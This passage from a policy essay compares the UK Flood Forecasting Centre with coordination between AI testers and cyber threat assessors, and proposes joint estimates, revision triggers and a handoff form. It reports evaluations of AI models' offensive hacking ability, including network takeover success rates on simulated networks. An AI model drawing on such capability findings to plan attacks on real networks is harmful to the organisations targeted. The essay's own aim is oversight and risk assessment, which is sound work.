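British flood forecasters faced a similar problem after severe floods in June and July 2007. The Met Office forecast the weather, and the Environment Agency forecast what rivers would do. The two already worked closely together, but Sir Michael Pitt, who reviewed the floods for the government, concluded that they needed a joint centre.

The *Impact Assessment of the Government's response to the Pitt Review* (2008), from the environment department, Defra, lists the gaps the centre was meant to close. Nobody could follow a developing flood from the weather forecast to the flooding itself, and nobody had a national picture. Emergency services got too little notice; they needed roughly one to five days. There was also too little forecasting of surface water floods, which happen when rain falls faster than it can drain away.

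Officials considered asking the two organisations to work more closely while staying separate. They dropped this option early because they found Pitt's case compelling, so the government never learned whether closer cooperation alone would have been enough.

The Flood Forecasting Centre opened in London in April 2009. The Environment Agency's *Flood risk management 10 years on* (2017) describes it as the first time that weather forecasters and river experts had come together in this way. At first, a meteorologist from the Met Office and a hydrologist from the Environment Agency sat side by side to write each forecast. The centre later trained its staff in both subjects, according to *Flood Forecasting Centre*, a government account of its first decade. One person can therefore learn work that used to take two specialists, though meteorology and hydrology are much closer than AI testing and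 intelligence analysis.

The forecasters also pass uncertainty from one step to the next without adding a margin each time. They run a weather model many times with slightly different inputs and feed the resulting rainfall forecasts into a model of river flow across England and Wales. *From drought to floods in 2012* (Pilling, Price and colleagues, 2014) describes a case in which the rainfall forecasts varied widely, but none of the resulting river flows meant a higher risk of flooding. If the weather forecasters had passed on only a worst case with a margin added, the river experts might have added their own margin and issued a needless warning.

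Forecasters combine the likelihood of a flood with its probable impact to choose one of four risk levels, from green to red. They send the result to governments, police, fire services and councils in a short document called the Flood Guidance Statement. According to the Flood Forecasting Centre's *Flood Guidance Statement* user guide, the statement covers the next five days, and the centre issues it every morning and again whenever the risk assessment changes. The centre's *Flood Guidance Statement* (2019) from one day in August gives the time of the next issue and a phone number for the forecaster on duty.

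On the morning of 21 June 2012, the centre's national model showed a raised risk of river flooding in northern England. New weather forecasts supported the higher rainfall totals, and regional teams ran "what if" scenarios on their local models. By mid-afternoon the centre had raised its warning from yellow to amber. Over the next few days, floods affected more than 1,000 properties.

### Did joining them improve the forecasts?

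The centre probably improved flood forecasts, but nobody has shown by how much. Its annual reviews have no scores from before 2009 to compare with.

The best early evidence comes from Cumbria, where record rain flooded about 1,800 properties in November 2009. The centre warned of a high risk of flooding and extreme danger to life 36 hours ahead. In *The Government's Response to Sir Michael Pitt's Review* (2009), Defra credited the weather forecasters and hydrologists working side by side. But a more detailed weather model, on trial since that summer, may also have helped. Defra's *The Government's Response to Sir Michael Pitt's Review* (2012) notes that the model performed particularly well in the same flood. Defra also wrote that the centre gave longer warnings than had previously been possible but still struggled to predict surface water floods, such as those in Cornwall in 2010.

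More recent scores are good but don't show steady improvement. In 2022–23 the Flood Forecasting Centre (2023) typically made its first correct forecast four days ahead for surface water and five days ahead for rivers, compared with targets of two and three. It forecast 74% of river flood impacts three days ahead and in the right county. The Flood Forecasting Centre (2024) reported 73% for the following year. These percentages also leave out false alarms, so a centre that forecast floods everywhere every day would score 100%.

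A body that scores its own forecasts can still publish wrong numbers. The Flood Forecasting Centre (2026) reports that it forecast 74% of 412 river impacts in 2024–25, or about 305, but 37% of 669 over three years, or about 248. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because the three years include 2024–25.

In 2008 officials expected the centre to cost £3.6 million for its first 16 months and about £1.2 million a year after that. They chose London even though Exeter was cheaper, partly to be close to government and the media. In 2011 the centre moved to Exeter, which helped to save more than £1 million a year. Unless the move eliminated almost all of its running costs, the centre must have cost well over £1.2 million a year to run in London.

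### Where AI differs from floods

Floods happen often enough for forecasters to learn from their mistakes. The centre could check its forecasts against 404 river impacts in 2023–24 alone. But NCSC had not detected a single attack using fully autonomous AI by July 2026, so its analysts had nothing to compare their estimates with.

Forecasting further ahead is also much harder, even for floods. In 2024–25, the centre forecast only about 40% of minor floods six to 30 days ahead. NCSC's assessments of AI cover a much longer period of one or two years.

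Criminals, unlike rivers, have intent and can react to a forecast. If they read that hospitals are poorly defended, they may attack more hospitals. If hospitals then improve their defences, the criminals may move on to schools. A good threat assessment can therefore change the thing it predicts, which makes it harder to score fairly.

The two flood organisations also had an easier handoff to fix than AI testers and threat assessors do. Hydrologists have equations that turn weather forecasters' rainfall figures into river flow, but no equation turns AI testers' success rates into a number of attacks. The flood forecasters had no intelligence sources to protect and didn't need a company's permission to measure a river.

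Some of the centre's habits would still be useful. Its staff follow the same routine every day, even in dry weather, so the process is familiar when a flood comes. Testers and threat analysts could practise together on things that happen often, forecasting, for example, how many AI-assisted attacks NCSC will record next month or whether the next open model will finish AISI's 32-step network attack. They would soon learn whether their forecasts tended to be too high or too low, though this would be only weak evidence of how well they could judge a rare disaster.

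### A joint estimate with triggers

Britain would probably do best to keep AISI and NCSC separate and have each lend a few people to a small permanent team. The team would draft a joint estimate, perhaps every six months, for both bodies to sign. This would keep the contact between assessors and decision-makers that the 1983 American committee valued, and AISI would not have to adopt GCHQ's secrecy rules. As the counterterrorism centres showed, sharing files isn't enough, so one member of the team should be responsible for keeping the estimate current.

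When the two bodies disagree, they should publish both numbers. Suppose AISI puts the chance of some attack at 40% and NCSC puts it at 15%. If they published only a compromise of 27.5%, a minister would not learn that they disagreed. A precaution that is worth taking whenever the chance is above 10% is justified on either estimate. But if it is worth taking only above 25%, the decision depends on which estimate is right, and the minister has to ask why the two bodies disagree.

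Negotiating a joint estimate takes time, so the bodies also need triggers for reviewing it between editions. CREST suggests that analysts look for "inflection points", where a technical breakthrough or a new use of AI sharply increases the danger, such as models that can write sophisticated malicious software by themselves. AISI and NCSC could define some of these as specific test results. When a trigger is met, analysts should have to review their estimate by a set date and publish the outcome, though they should be free to conclude that nothing has changed.

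Testers also need to run enough attempts for a trigger to be reliable. Suppose analysts must review their estimate whenever a model succeeds in at least half of its attempts on some test. With ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 30% would set off a false alarm 15% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 70% would fail to trigger a review 5% of the time. With 20 attempts, these figures fall to 5% and 2%.

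### A model handoff document

Whichever arrangement a government chooses, testers could attach a one-page form to every finding they pass on. The form would have six entries, each meant to prevent a failure that has already happened or easily could. The table shows the form completed for AISI's May 2026 finding on time horizons for hacking tasks and the newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI published most of the figures, but the margin, expiry date and triggers are suggestions.

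| Entry | AISI's May 2026 finding | Failure it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Test conditions | Self-contained tasks with a token cap, and small networks with no defenders and the attacker already inside. Full list attached | Readers mistake a simulation for a real company |
| Full distribution | Doubling every 4.7 months, or 4.1 to 5.0 when AISI leaves out one model at a time. The two newest models are well above the trend. Network takeovers in 6 of 10 attempts (true rate plausibly 26–88%) and 3 of 10 (7–65%). Success rates for each task attached | Readers treat a central estimate as certain |
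| Sources already used | AISI's own tests. METR's trend for software tasks is a comparison and not a second test of hacking | Analysts count one test twice |
| Safety margin | None added. Analysts should allow for progress since February and for attackers who spend more than the token cap | Everyone adds a margin, or nobody does |
| Expiry date | Early July 2026 | Officials rely on old evidence |
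| Revision triggers | An open model finishes either network, or any model takes over a network with active defenders | Analysts wait for the next scheduled assessment |

The finding expires in July, one doubling time after AISI made its February estimate. An eight-month doubling time would have put the expiry date in October, so July is a cautious choice. After that date, officials could still use the finding, but they would have to say that it had expired or ask AISI for a newer one.

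Both entries would have made a difference in the summer of 2026. The Chinese open model Kimi K3 finished the 32-step network in July, so NCSC would have had to review its estimate then instead of waiting for its autumn assessment. In September, Narayan would have had to replace the 4.7-month figure or tell Parliament it was out of date. However, AISI and NCSC would have chosen the trigger in May, before seeing what happened, and might have picked one that Kimi K3 didn't meet.

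AI companies could use the same form for their own judgements. If Anthropic had completed it for Mythos 5.2, the last entry would have answered Mowshowitz's question about which score would have crossed the threshold.

### Objections to the document

The Flood Forecasting Centre's experience seems to count against using the form. The centre has gone from nearly 40 products to one main one. One of its managers, Russell Turner, says its users want a single easy message and not the probabilities behind it: "We don't show people our workings out, they trust us". In a 2022 survey, 86% of users were satisfied with the service. This is a strong argument against giving the form to ministers or hospital managers, but a weaker one against giving it to analysts, who have to build on the finding. The centre's own forecasters see the whole range of rainfall forecasts before they write their message. They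 have also earned trust by making forecasts that people can check within days, which AI threat analysts can't yet do.

Secrecy is a harder problem. An intelligence agency that can't name its sources could give each one a code number, so analysts could see when two reports relied on the same source without learning what it was. But a code could still hint at the source, for example if the same number appeared only in reports about one foreign company. Agencies might refuse to use codes for their most sensitive sources, which often support the most important judgements.

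People can also fill in a form without thinking. Testers under pressure may copy the conditions from the previous report and choose an expiry date that suits their schedule. They may also avoid running a test that would set off a trigger and create more work. An outside reviewer who checked a few forms each year could catch some of this, but the reviews would take time from a small institute that already struggles to build tests fast enough.

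Triggers can also narrow analysts' attention. Analysts waiting for an open model to complete an attack on a simulated network may pay less attention to events nobody listed as triggers, such as the attacks by AI agents on real organisations in the summer of 2026. Analysts would need permission to reopen an estimate for any good reason, even if no trigger had fired.

The most serious objection is that a better form can't supply missing evidence. Even with a perfect form, NCSC's analysts would know exactly what AISI had tested, but not how many British companies resemble the simulated network or how many gangs want to attack them. The money might be better spent on surveys of company defences or on tests against human defenders. The form is cheap enough that a government could fund this work as well, but ministers might treat the form as a solution and put off the more expensive work.

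Nobody knows whether the form would improve analysts' judgements. A government could find out fairly cheaply by giving the form to half of a group of analysts and an ordinary summary of the same finding to the other half. Each analyst would estimate the chance that the model could take over a real company's network, and explain the estimate. If the analysts with the form were no better than the others at spotting that the simulated networks had no defenders, the government should drop the form.
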